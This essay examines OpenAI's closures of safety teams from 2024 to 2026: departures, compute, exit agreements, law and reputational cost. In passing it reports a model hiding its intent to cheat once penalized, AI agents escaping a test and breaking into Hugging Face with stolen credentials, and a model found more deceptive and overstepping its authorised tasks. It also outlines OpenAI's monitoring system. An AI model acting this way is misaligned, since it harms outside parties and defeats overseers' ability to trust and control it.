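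Even honest reorganisations can add up to a large loss. Some of Brundage's projects were due to go to Mission Alignment in late 2024. That team closed 16 months later, and its members went to posts that OpenAI didn't name. Five months after that, Achiam left too. For the work to continue after each change, somebody has to learn it and a new manager has to decide that it is still worth doing. If four-fifths of the work survives each change, only about half is left after three, even though every manager could truthfully say that most of it had carried on.

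## Whether the safety work outlived the teams

Outsiders can trace the people and research from the teams OpenAI closed fairly well. Tracing resources and authority is harder, because the company keeps its compute budgets private and usually reveals who has authority only when it stops something.

### Where the staff went

In August 2024, three months after Superalignment closed, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. He had left in April. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate and named eight researchers who had left after Sutskever and Leike. One was John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who took over the company's alignment work after Leike and left for Anthropic that August, less than three months later.

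If a fifth of the staff leave in a normal year, a group of 30 should lose about four people in eight months, but this one lost about 14. Colleagues sometimes leave together, so a single quarrel could explain several of the departures, but Kokotajlo didn't think they were coordinated and described "people sort of individually giving up".

His estimate has weaknesses. He was a critic of the company, and he had left before most of the others, so he presumably relied on friends who were still there. But in the reply Goldman quotes, OpenAI's spokesperson praised the company's safety record and did not dispute the numbers.

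The estimate also covers AGI safety in general rather than Superalignment. If all 25 members of that team were among Kokotajlo's 30, then between 9 and 14 of them had gone, or roughly a third to just over half. He counted how many of the original group remained, so his figure leaves out anyone OpenAI hired as replacements.

Kokotajlo also provided some of the best evidence for the reorganisation view. He told Goldman that some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. He had no reason to flatter OpenAI, so this is probably true, but he didn't say how many had moved.

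Much less is known about AGI Readiness. The economists moved together, while Brundage and Rosie Campbell left. Nobody has published a list of the other members, so outsiders can't calculate how many stayed. Safety staff kept leaving after the team closed. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the safety researcher Steven Adler had quit, and described his exit as part of an exodus. Josh Achiam is the only one of Mission Alignment's six or seven members whose later career is public, and he left in July 2026.

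Several of the people who left OpenAI, including Leike, Schulman and Sutskever, went to work on the same problem at rival companies. The closure of Superalignment therefore set the research back less than the departures suggest. But research that a rival pays for isn't evidence that OpenAI stayed committed to it.

### The research after May 2024

OpenAI kept publishing alignment research after it closed Superalignment in May 2024, although some of the first papers came from the old team. In June it published a method for finding recognisable concepts inside GPT-4, with Sutskever and Leike among the authors. In July it published experiments, also co-authored by Leike, in which a strong model learned to write solutions that a weaker model could check. Researchers take months to write up their results, so counting papers from before and after the closure would credit the new organisation with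 work done under the old one.

The later papers are better evidence. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described how they caught a model cheating at programming tasks. They had a second, weaker model read its written reasoning, an approach close to Superalignment's old problem of how a weaker supervisor can control a stronger system. They also found that when they penalized the model for thinking about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. That September, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research published tests for models that secretly pursue their own aims, and a training method that made this behavior rarer.

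By August 2026, OpenAI was using this kind of monitoring on its own training runs. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every fragment of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft or unauthorised access. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

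This is serious safety work, and OpenAI would probably have needed something like it whatever happened to Superalignment. But it concerns models the company is training now. Superalignment had until July 2027 to find methods for systems much smarter than people, and no later team seems to have taken on that goal or its deadline.

The difference between the two kinds of research has also shrunk since 2023, when Superalignment's problem still lay in the future. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. To control its current models, a company now has to work on much of the problem it once gave to a separate team.

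Counting publications is a poor way to judge whether the safety work outlived the teams, because every entry counts equally, whether it reports a year of alignment research or a product launch. In autumn 2026, the list on OpenAI's *Safety* page included new protections for teenagers, a tool for stopping AI workloads and the launch of a cybersecurity model, which the company labelled as a product.

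Fewer papers wouldn't necessarily mean less research either. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI, and Brundage had complained about similar limits. If they were right, OpenAI may have done research that outsiders never saw. A list of publications also can't show what the researchers would have found with a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023.

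### Compute for safety since the pledge

OpenAI has apparently not published a later figure for safety's share of its total compute. The closest is its estimate that the new monitoring requires additional compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it during training, so the estimate is narrower than "20% more compute" suggests. For example, if monitored inference takes up a quarter of OpenAI's compute, the monitors add only 5% to the total.

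The company hasn't said what the real proportion is. Even a company that was not committed to safety might pay for monitoring after its agents had broken into somebody else's servers, because a second break-in would be very bad for business.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to move its research into more secure computing environments, and many jobs involving its new model, Astra, stayed paused until they could be moved. OpenAI wrote that it was moving safety and alignment work first, which is nearly the opposite of the routine refusals that Kahn's sources described in 2024. But the company didn't say how much computing power that work would get, so the allocation may have been small.

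The company was also very short of chips that autumn. By 11 September, so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Reserving a fixed share of its chips for safety would be expensive for a company that is turning away paying customers, so a pledge like the one in 2023 would be a strong signal if OpenAI made it now and kept it.

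### Whether safety findings still stop work

Critics of OpenAI's July 2026 merger of safety and research expected the safety staff to lose influence over launches. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, replacing Johannes Heidecke, who had held the post since 2024. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

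OpenAI's safety staff had no formal veto to lose when their teams were dissolved. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework also sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

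The first test came within a month. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, about a week after the date the Financial Times gave for the end of Preparedness. So even if that team had closed, which OpenAI denies, somebody was still making its measurements and the leadership was still acting on them.

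OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also describes a slowdown, not a halt. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. The pause lasted two weeks for its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

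In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected scientists' comments on the decision.

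| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What it continued or released |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Work on Astra that didn't meet the new security rules | Work on Astra that met them |
| By 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run indefinitely | Smaller training runs and tests |
| By 11 September | | GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | |
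| Mid-November | | GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that safety findings still influence what it does. The model had a planned release date, and the problem was alignment, which is much closer to Superalignment's subject than hacking is. The decision also came after the merger, so OpenAI could still stop a launch under the new reporting line. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

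The delays were fairly short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within five weeks of its warning about the model's hacking ability, and GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after news that it had shelved the previous version. A short delay is fine if the staff fixed the problem in that time, but the leadership could instead have relaxed the standard. Outsiders would need the test results for both versions to know which happened.

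It is also hard to know how much credit a company deserves for stopping just after a scandal. Suppose delaying a launch would cost it 30 and a serious incident would cost it 200. If the managers think the chance of an incident is 5%, the expected loss is 10, so they launch. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, they might put the chance at 20%. The expected loss is then 40, so they delay, even if they care only about money. The delay protects the public equally well whatever their motive, but it is weaker evidence of what they value than the same delay would have been in 2023.

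Outsiders see only the warnings that OpenAI's leadership accepted, because the company doesn't publish the recommendations its leaders reject. If the safety staff got two stops in 2026, outsiders can't tell whether they asked for three, which would mean they had a lot of authority, or twenty, which would mean they had very little.

### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to audit the incident independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager, although many headlines referred to three researchers.

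OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that there had been a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't connect the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. In a public statement quoted by ABC News, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no details.

The three gave their side in a four-page letter on 8 October and in separate posts:

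- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department hadn't acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni, who worked on keeping AI models possible to monitor, believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

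They also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, which had published an article on the subject on 1 September.

Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is right. Korbak and Wang describe different accusations, which is a little odd if the company had one clear case against all three. But an investigation may well find several kinds of violation, and a company may also have good legal reasons not to discuss former staff in public. The three also have a reason to describe their dismissal as retaliation. Still, it counts against OpenAI that it left so much of the suspicion unanswered when the people it dismissed included its main contact with an outside auditor.

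The effect on the remaining staff depends less on who is right. An auditor like METR needs employees who will answer its questions. Employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong can't tell which answers might get them fired, so the careful ones will say less. The letter warns that this could happen and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors less access. If staff stop passing on bad news, OpenAI's leaders will also have fewer findings to act on, and the rules for stopping a launch will have less effect.

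### Robinson's resignation

Two days after the news of the dismissals, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had quit OpenAI. In his three and a half years there, he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

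Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson calling his colleagues smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's method of releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. Robinson argued that the failures this method inevitably produces become more dangerous as the models improve, and he wanted safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI makes sure its models don't outgrow its ability to manage them, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

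OpenAI had made the same comparison five days before his essay appeared, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September. It argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it, ideally in a safety case, the kind of structured argument from evidence that other safety-critical industries use. But OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star" and warned that it would be hard to make the argument as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors. Robinson and OpenAI therefore want roughly the same safeguards eventually, but Robinson thinks the company should stop rushing from launch to launch until it has them.

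His essay makes it harder to treat the pauses of 2026 as proof that OpenAI's safety culture is healthy. He helped write the rules behind the August slowdown and still concluded that the company wasn't careful enough. He may have a higher standard than most people, but the pauses also fit his criticism quite well, since OpenAI tightened its monitoring and isolation only after its agents had broken into another company.

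### What OpenAI kept

The research survived best, though OpenAI now focuses more on the models it is training than on the distant future systems Superalignment was set up to study. Safety findings can still stop work, and the best evidence of this is from 2026. It is still unknown whether safety staff can win when leadership disagrees with them.

The old safety staff fared much worse. Both leaders of Superalignment left, as did the man who replaced them, and about half of the wider group had gone by the end of that summer. Nobody outside OpenAI can say what happened to the compute.

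This only partly supports the reorganisation view. OpenAI clearly didn't abandon safety work, though some of its critics in 2024 expected it to. But if it had just moved that work to new teams, the same people should have kept doing it, and too many of them left for that to be the whole explanation. Much of OpenAI's safety work by late 2026 looks more like a second investment, made largely because its models had become dangerous enough to cause the company trouble.

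## Whether outsiders notice a dissolution, and what it costs the company

In the earlier model, a company that wanted only a good reputation could benefit from closing its safety team after three quarters, as long as outsiders had less than a 75% chance of noticing. If they noticed, the company lost 40, two-thirds of the reputation it had gained. Both numbers were guesses. OpenAI's record gives a fair idea of how often outsiders notice a closure, and a much rougher idea of how much the company loses when they do.

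### Who revealed each closure

OpenAI itself announced the Superalignment team, but outsiders first heard from someone else that the team had ended. The same is true of the other three teams, if Preparedness did end.

| Team | Who revealed the end | How long afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Reporters, after both leaders had resigned | Three days after the first resignation, but weeks after the change began, according to OpenAI |
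| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage, its leader, when he resigned | No delay, since some members had yet to move |
| Mission Alignment | Platformer | Some weeks |
| Preparedness (disputed) | The Financial Times | Two to three weeks |

The reported dates for the Superalignment team's closure seem to conflict. Kahn reported that OpenAI told the remaining staff about the closure after their leaders had resigned, but the company told Axios that the change was already weeks old. Both could be true if managers had started moving the work before they told the whole team. In that case, outsiders found out almost as soon as the researchers did.

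Outsiders quickly found out about OpenAI's closure of the team because Leike explained himself publicly. His critical thread came out on the same day as the news of the closure, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. His accusation also changed the focus of the coverage. Goldman and Kahn (2024) put it in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Without his accusation, reporters would have had only a reorganisation and two departures to write about.

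Brundage's announcement came even faster. Meyer noticed that Brundage had thanked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for comments on a draft, so it wasn't a leak. If Brundage had moved to another job at OpenAI, outsiders might have waited much longer to hear that his team was gone.

Nobody resigned in public when OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team. Outsiders learned of the closure in February 2026, when Platformer reported that OpenAI had transferred the staff "in recent weeks". Changes of leader can also go unnoticed for a while. In April 2025, Obsolete reported that the head of Preparedness had left that role weeks earlier, a change that had come to light through his LinkedIn profile.

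The table doesn't show that outsiders always notice a closure, because one that nobody noticed wouldn't be in it. All four teams also had public names and leaders whom journalists knew, so they were much easier to track than an unnamed group of eight people in the research division.

Outsiders were far slower to notice the lack of chips, and the public apparently heard nothing about it while the team still existed. Kahn's report on the shortage appeared on 21 May 2024, four days after news of the closure and probably more than seven months after Superalignment's first full budget quarter began. The New Yorker's estimate that the team received 1% to 2% of the company's compute came almost two years after that.

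### The exit agreements

OpenAI's staff stayed silent partly because talking could cost them a lot of money. On 17 May 2024, the day the news of Superalignment's end came out, Vox described the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to the Vox passage that Willison (2024) quotes, the agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who broke it or refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

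Companies often pay departing staff extra to keep quiet, and staff who would rather talk can turn the money down. OpenAI's agreement was harsher because it put vested equity at risk, which is pay that employees have already earned. An employee who told a reporter that the promised chips never arrived might have lost several years' pay.

Altman replied that Saturday, saying the company had never used the provision, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he also wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he hadn't known about the clause but should have.

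Even if all of this is true, the clause may have kept people quiet. OpenAI never took anyone's shares, but it would have had no reason to if people stayed silent for fear of losing them. Kahn's sources had that fear, and they spoke to him anonymously.

Exit agreements could make the public less likely to learn that a team has closed. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of disclosing the closure, whatever their colleagues do, and an exit agreement cuts that chance to 2%.

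| Chance that each member speaks | Chance that at least one speaks, team of 25 | Chance that at least one speaks, team of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 52% |
| 2% | 40% | 13% |

Only the large team without the agreement exceeds the model's 75% threshold. Real colleagues influence each other, so the true chances would differ, but a team the size of Superalignment is clearly harder to close quietly than one the size of Mission Alignment. Employees' fear of losing their shares can cancel this advantage of size.

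Within days of the story, OpenAI told the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper that it was contacting former employees who had signed the standard agreement. It was releasing them from the ban on criticism and promised not to cancel their equity. A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the company hadn't said it was contacting all of them. Anyone left out would still be bound by the agreement, and so couldn't tell people they had been left out.

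That was a reasonable suspicion at the time, though several former safety staff have since criticised OpenAI under their own names. The change also makes it easier to take Brundage's friendly farewell at face value, since he wrote it five months later. Current employees, however, still have a duty of confidentiality and a job to lose, and the dismissals of October 2026 will have reminded them of both.

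### The Preparedness dispute

On 17 August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's separate subjects, such as biological risk and hacking. According to Engadget, OpenAI described the cuts as part of "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public, and Altman had asked employees to give up "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

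Greg Brockman presented the restructuring as an improvement. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as saying that more capable technology needed "more robust" safeguards, and that the new arrangement would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

The next day an OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget apologised for the first version of its story and added that the only change to the team was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led it.

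The Next Web, which had also repeated the report without asking OpenAI for comment, was less willing to back down. Its update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its story and that both sides described much the same arrangement, with the work divided by subject among senior people. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

OpenAI and the Financial Times agree on most of what happened but disagree on whether to call it disbanding. The one factual question left is whether the subject leaders belong to a team called Preparedness or to other teams. The Financial Times put them in other teams. Engadget's correction implies that they stayed in Preparedness and that the only change was that the team no longer has a head.

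Even a full organisation chart might not settle the matter, because nobody has an agreed test for when a team has been disbanded.

| Possible test | Preparedness after July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The name is still in use | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Somebody still does the work | Yes, both accounts agree |
| The team has a head of its own | Scandinaro has left the post, and OpenAI's statement named no successor |
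| The members work as one unit | Disputed |
| The team has its own budget | Not known |

OpenAI can honestly say that the Preparedness team exists if a team needs only a name and work to do. If a team also needs its own leader and budget, Preparedness no longer qualified by August, because it had lost its own leader and Jain is in charge of all the safety teams. But a company can leave a post empty for a few weeks without having closed the team. Outsiders would learn more from whether OpenAI later appoints a new head of Preparedness than they did from its denial.

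OpenAI hasn't been consistent about what counts as a dissolution either. In May 2024 it said that Superalignment's work would be "more deeply integrated" with its research teams, which is very close to what Brockman said in August 2026. In 2024, though, the company accepted that a team had ended.

Safety depends on whether somebody still looks at all the risks together. Constantin wrote that "no single team now holds the whole picture". Jain may have that overall view, but she also has to run every other kind of safety work.

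The dispute also shows that outsiders can accept reports of a closure that may not have happened, and that corrections don't reach everyone. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, records the disbanding as a fact and classes it as a hazard.

False alarms weaken the deterrent against closing a safety team, because a company that keeps funding its team may get bad press anyway. Suppose a company expects to lose 40 if outsiders believe it has closed its team. If they believe this 90% of the time when it is true and never when it is false, closing the team adds 36 to the company's expected loss. If they also believe it 30% of the time when the company has kept the team, the company already expects to lose 12, so closing the team adds only 24.

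### Whether the law would reveal a closure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers large developers of frontier models, including OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco. But it doesn't require a company to report how many safety staff it has, how much compute they get or whether it has closed a team.

The law requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance that makes sure the company follows it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Closing a safety team would therefore become public if the framework depended on that team. But OpenAI's framework leaves the important decisions to its leadership, so the company could probably split up the researchers who do the measurements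 without changing the framework.

The Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams would have been even further outside the law's scope, because none of their work was a procedure for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, mainly people whose job is to deal with the risk of serious incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. A researcher whose team gets a tenth of its promised chips would struggle to show either, and SB 53 doesn't protect that researcher for talking to a journalist. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel whose reports reach the directors, which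 may help a board find out about a cut in resources but won't inform the public.

The law's ban on false statements is more relevant to the Preparedness dispute. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI's denial is therefore slightly better evidence than a denial would have been in 2024. The difference is small because a prosecutor would have to prove what "disbanded" means, and a $1 million penalty equals about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at $40 billion a year.

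OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people responsible for severe risks appropriate resources, explicitly including computing power. This is much closer to what outsiders want to know. But the companies send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries at most, so a regulator could learn of a cut to these resources long before other outsiders did.

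Stock-market rules would add a little more scrutiny once OpenAI's shares are publicly traded. Listed American companies must promptly tell investors when certain top executives leave, but a head of safety usually isn't one of them. Shareholders could sue a listed company that boasted about a safety team it had already closed, but they would have to show that the team mattered to the share price.

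None of these rules would have reliably revealed the closures in the table. Outsiders still depend on people who leave and reporters with sources to learn about such closures.

### What OpenAI lost

OpenAI's clearest loss was staff, several of whom went to rivals. Leike and John Schulman went to Anthropic. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work, left in November 2024. According to Obsolete, she then joined Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded, and Schulman moved there too in February 2025.

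The closures didn't cause all of these departures. Sutskever and Leike resigned before the news of Superalignment's end, and people may leave for the same reasons that led the company to close the team. OpenAI's reputation also hadn't put off every safety specialist at its main rival. It hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, around the time that Mission Alignment closed.

Losing safety staff also hurts a company most when it values their research. A company that funded them for the sake of appearances loses people whose work it didn't much care about, and saves their salaries. The loss seriously deters such a company only when those people are also useful for products, as Schulman was, having helped to create ChatGPT.

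Customers' reactions are harder to judge. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $40 billion in August 2026, up by more than 66% since the end of 2025, according to CTech's summary of the Financial Times report. That growth doesn't establish that customers were indifferent to the closures, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have earned if it had kept the teams. If it would have earned $42 billion, the closures were costing it $2 billion a year even though its revenue was growing very fast.

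Anthropic's revenue is a slightly better clue. By the same account it had reached $47 billion, and Axios reported that Brockman wanted to move OpenAI past Anthropic in sales to businesses. Anthropic advertises itself as the more careful company, and some customers may have chosen it for that reason, but a preference for its models is probably the larger part of the explanation.

Customers who leave a company because it dissolved its safety team may not find a more careful rival. Axios noted in May 2024 that Google and Meta had also spread their safety and responsibility staff across other teams.

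The dissolutions don't seem to have put investors off. About five months after Superalignment closed, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, according to Meyer. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that by the spring of 2026 it was worth $852 billion, more than five times as much, and CTech put its possible stock market value at around $1 trillion. OpenAI might have been worth more with its safety teams intact. But dissolving a safety team may make a company more attractive to some investors, who like it to drop work unrelated to its products. OpenAI presumably had them in mind when it called the Preparedness changes streamlining.

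OpenAI won Elon Musk's lawsuit over its nonprofit mission because he sued too late, so the win doesn't show that the company kept to that mission. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had missed the legal time limit of two to three years. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

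So the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or neglected safety, and the lawsuit wasn't about the compute pledge. The team closures came up as evidence, and OpenAI responded with testimony from Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on its board. According to KTVU, he testified that about 200 people worked on safety at the company and that he had not seen it put profit first. He listed Preparedness as one of the safety teams, less than three months before it reportedly ended.

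Musk's lawsuit was a burden on OpenAI even though it failed. Altman and Brockman had to testify, and Musk was seeking about $150 billion. The team closures account for some of that burden because they gave his lawyers a witness, Rosie Campbell, but he would almost certainly have sued anyway.

The closures have also given OpenAI's critics material they can reuse. In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published a long dossier called *The OpenAI Files*. According to *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025), much of it had already appeared in the press. A month earlier, OpenAI had dropped its plan to become independent of its nonprofit. Critics had fought that plan hard, and the company's record of broken promises on safety helped their case. They had plenty of other arguments, but if that record changed the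 outcome even slightly, this may have been the closures' most damaging consequence for OpenAI.

The exit agreements are the best example of a penalty that worked. Altman apologised within about a day of the Vox story, and the company began releasing people from the agreements within about a week. There was a document anyone could read, the problem affected every employee who owned shares, and fixing it cost OpenAI almost nothing. The same week's publicity didn't get Superalignment the compute it had been pledged. The terms of that pledge were vague, it mattered directly to a few dozen people, and keeping it would have taken a lot of chips.

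### Experiments on backing down

Political scientists have measured more directly how people react to a broken commitment. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz gave American adults a story in which one country invades its neighbour. In one version, the US president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, the president threatens to push the invaders back by force, then does nothing. The invasion goes ahead and American troops stay at home in both versions, so the main difference is the empty threat.

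When the president had stayed out from the start, 33% of people disapproved, compared with 49% when the president had made a threat and backed down. The gap of 16 percentage points is the audience cost, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce one that large. It was larger when the president had gone further before backing down, and among politically active people, who have the most influence on what a government does.

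This supports the idea that people punish breaking a promise more than never making one. If the same holds for AI companies, outsiders think less of OpenAI for promising a fifth of its chips and not delivering them than they would have if it had never mentioned a figure.

The experiment is very different from the dissolution of a safety team. Everyone in it read that the president had made a threat and hadn't carried it out, so it measured only the size of the penalty once people know. It also measured disapproval in a survey rather than lost sales. Unlike voters who disapprove of a president, most people who disapprove of OpenAI have no vote on who runs it. Some of the 16 points may also come from people who disliked the threat itself. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, found that part of the public punishes leaders for threatening force at all. Hardly anyone objects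 to a company promising to fund safety research, so the penalty for a company could be smaller.

A company can also explain why it dissolved a team. In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that a president who cited new information faced a smaller penalty for backing down. Altman and Brockman did something similar in May 2024, when they argued that OpenAI's experience pointed to a different kind of safety work. Such an explanation may reduce the penalty whether or not it is the real reason. It is easier to give when outsiders disagree about whether the company has backed down.

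### Putting the evidence into the model

The chance that outsiders notice depends on what the company cuts. It seems to be about 90% when the company closes a team like Superalignment, which had 25 staff and two famous leaders. It may be closer to 50% for a team of seven whose leader stays at the company, although Platformer did find out about Mission Alignment. If the company keeps a team but cuts its compute, a sensible guess is about 20% within the first year, since outsiders learned about Superalignment's compute shortage only after the team had closed.

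The penalty is mostly guesswork, but the staff losses allow a crude estimate. Suppose the whole reputation of 60 came from the company's ability to attract and keep safety staff. Losing about 14 of 30, the estimate Goldman reported, would then be a penalty of 28. That is too high if many of them would have left anyway, and too low if customers or regulators also trusted the company less.

If the penalty is 28 and the chance of exposure is 90%, an uncommitted company that closes its team after three quarters spends 30 on the team and loses about 25 on average to the penalty. The total of 55 is a little less than the 60 it gained, so the penalty would have to be above 33 to deter it. These figures are too rough to show whether fear of bad press would protect a well-known team.

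Underfunding is a much clearer case. A company that gives its team a tenth of the promised resources for all four years spends 16. With a 20% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to be more than 220 for the company to expect a net loss. That is almost four times what the reputation was worth, and nothing in OpenAI's record since 2024 suggests a loss that large.

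## What a dissolution reveals about the original investment

The threat of bad press is not enough to keep every safety team open, so outsiders will continue to hear about closures and have to interpret them. A closure is evidence about the original investment only if it is more likely under one explanation of that investment than under another.

Suppose a piano teacher takes on a new pupil who is equally likely to want to play or to want people to think he plays. The pupil quits within a year. If 75% of pupils who want people to think they play quit that soon, but so do 50% of those who want to play, the chance that this pupil wanted to play falls only from 50% to 40%. If instead just 5% of pupils who want to play quit that soon, the chance falls to about 6%.

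What a closure reveals about an AI company's original investment depends heavily on how often companies that meant well close their safety teams anyway. Outsiders can't measure this directly because they don't know which companies meant well, but the overall closure rate sets some limits. If half of all companies mean well and only 5% of all safety teams close within two years, the well-meaning companies close at most 10% of theirs, and a closure looks bad. If 40% of all teams close, the rate among well-meaning companies could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

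### Closures at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Three large technology companies closed responsible AI teams between November 2022 and November 2023. These teams mostly worked on harms from existing products, such as biased algorithms, so they are only roughly comparable to a team like Superalignment.

Twitter's team audited the company's own algorithms. According to Gizmodo (2022), Twitter stopped using an automatic image-cropping tool after the team found evidence of racial bias in it. A company that changes its product because of a team's findings was probably serious about the investment. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter, and about a week later the company laid off everyone on the team except one person. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, cites a Wired report that the staff knew what Musk intended and rushed to publish months of research before he took over.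 The closure is strong evidence of Musk's priorities, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the managers who set up the team.

Microsoft's case is harder to interpret. Its ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. In October 2022 the company cut it to about seven, mostly through transfers. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". He also said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, with more of its work happening inside the product teams. Five months later he told the remaining staff that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

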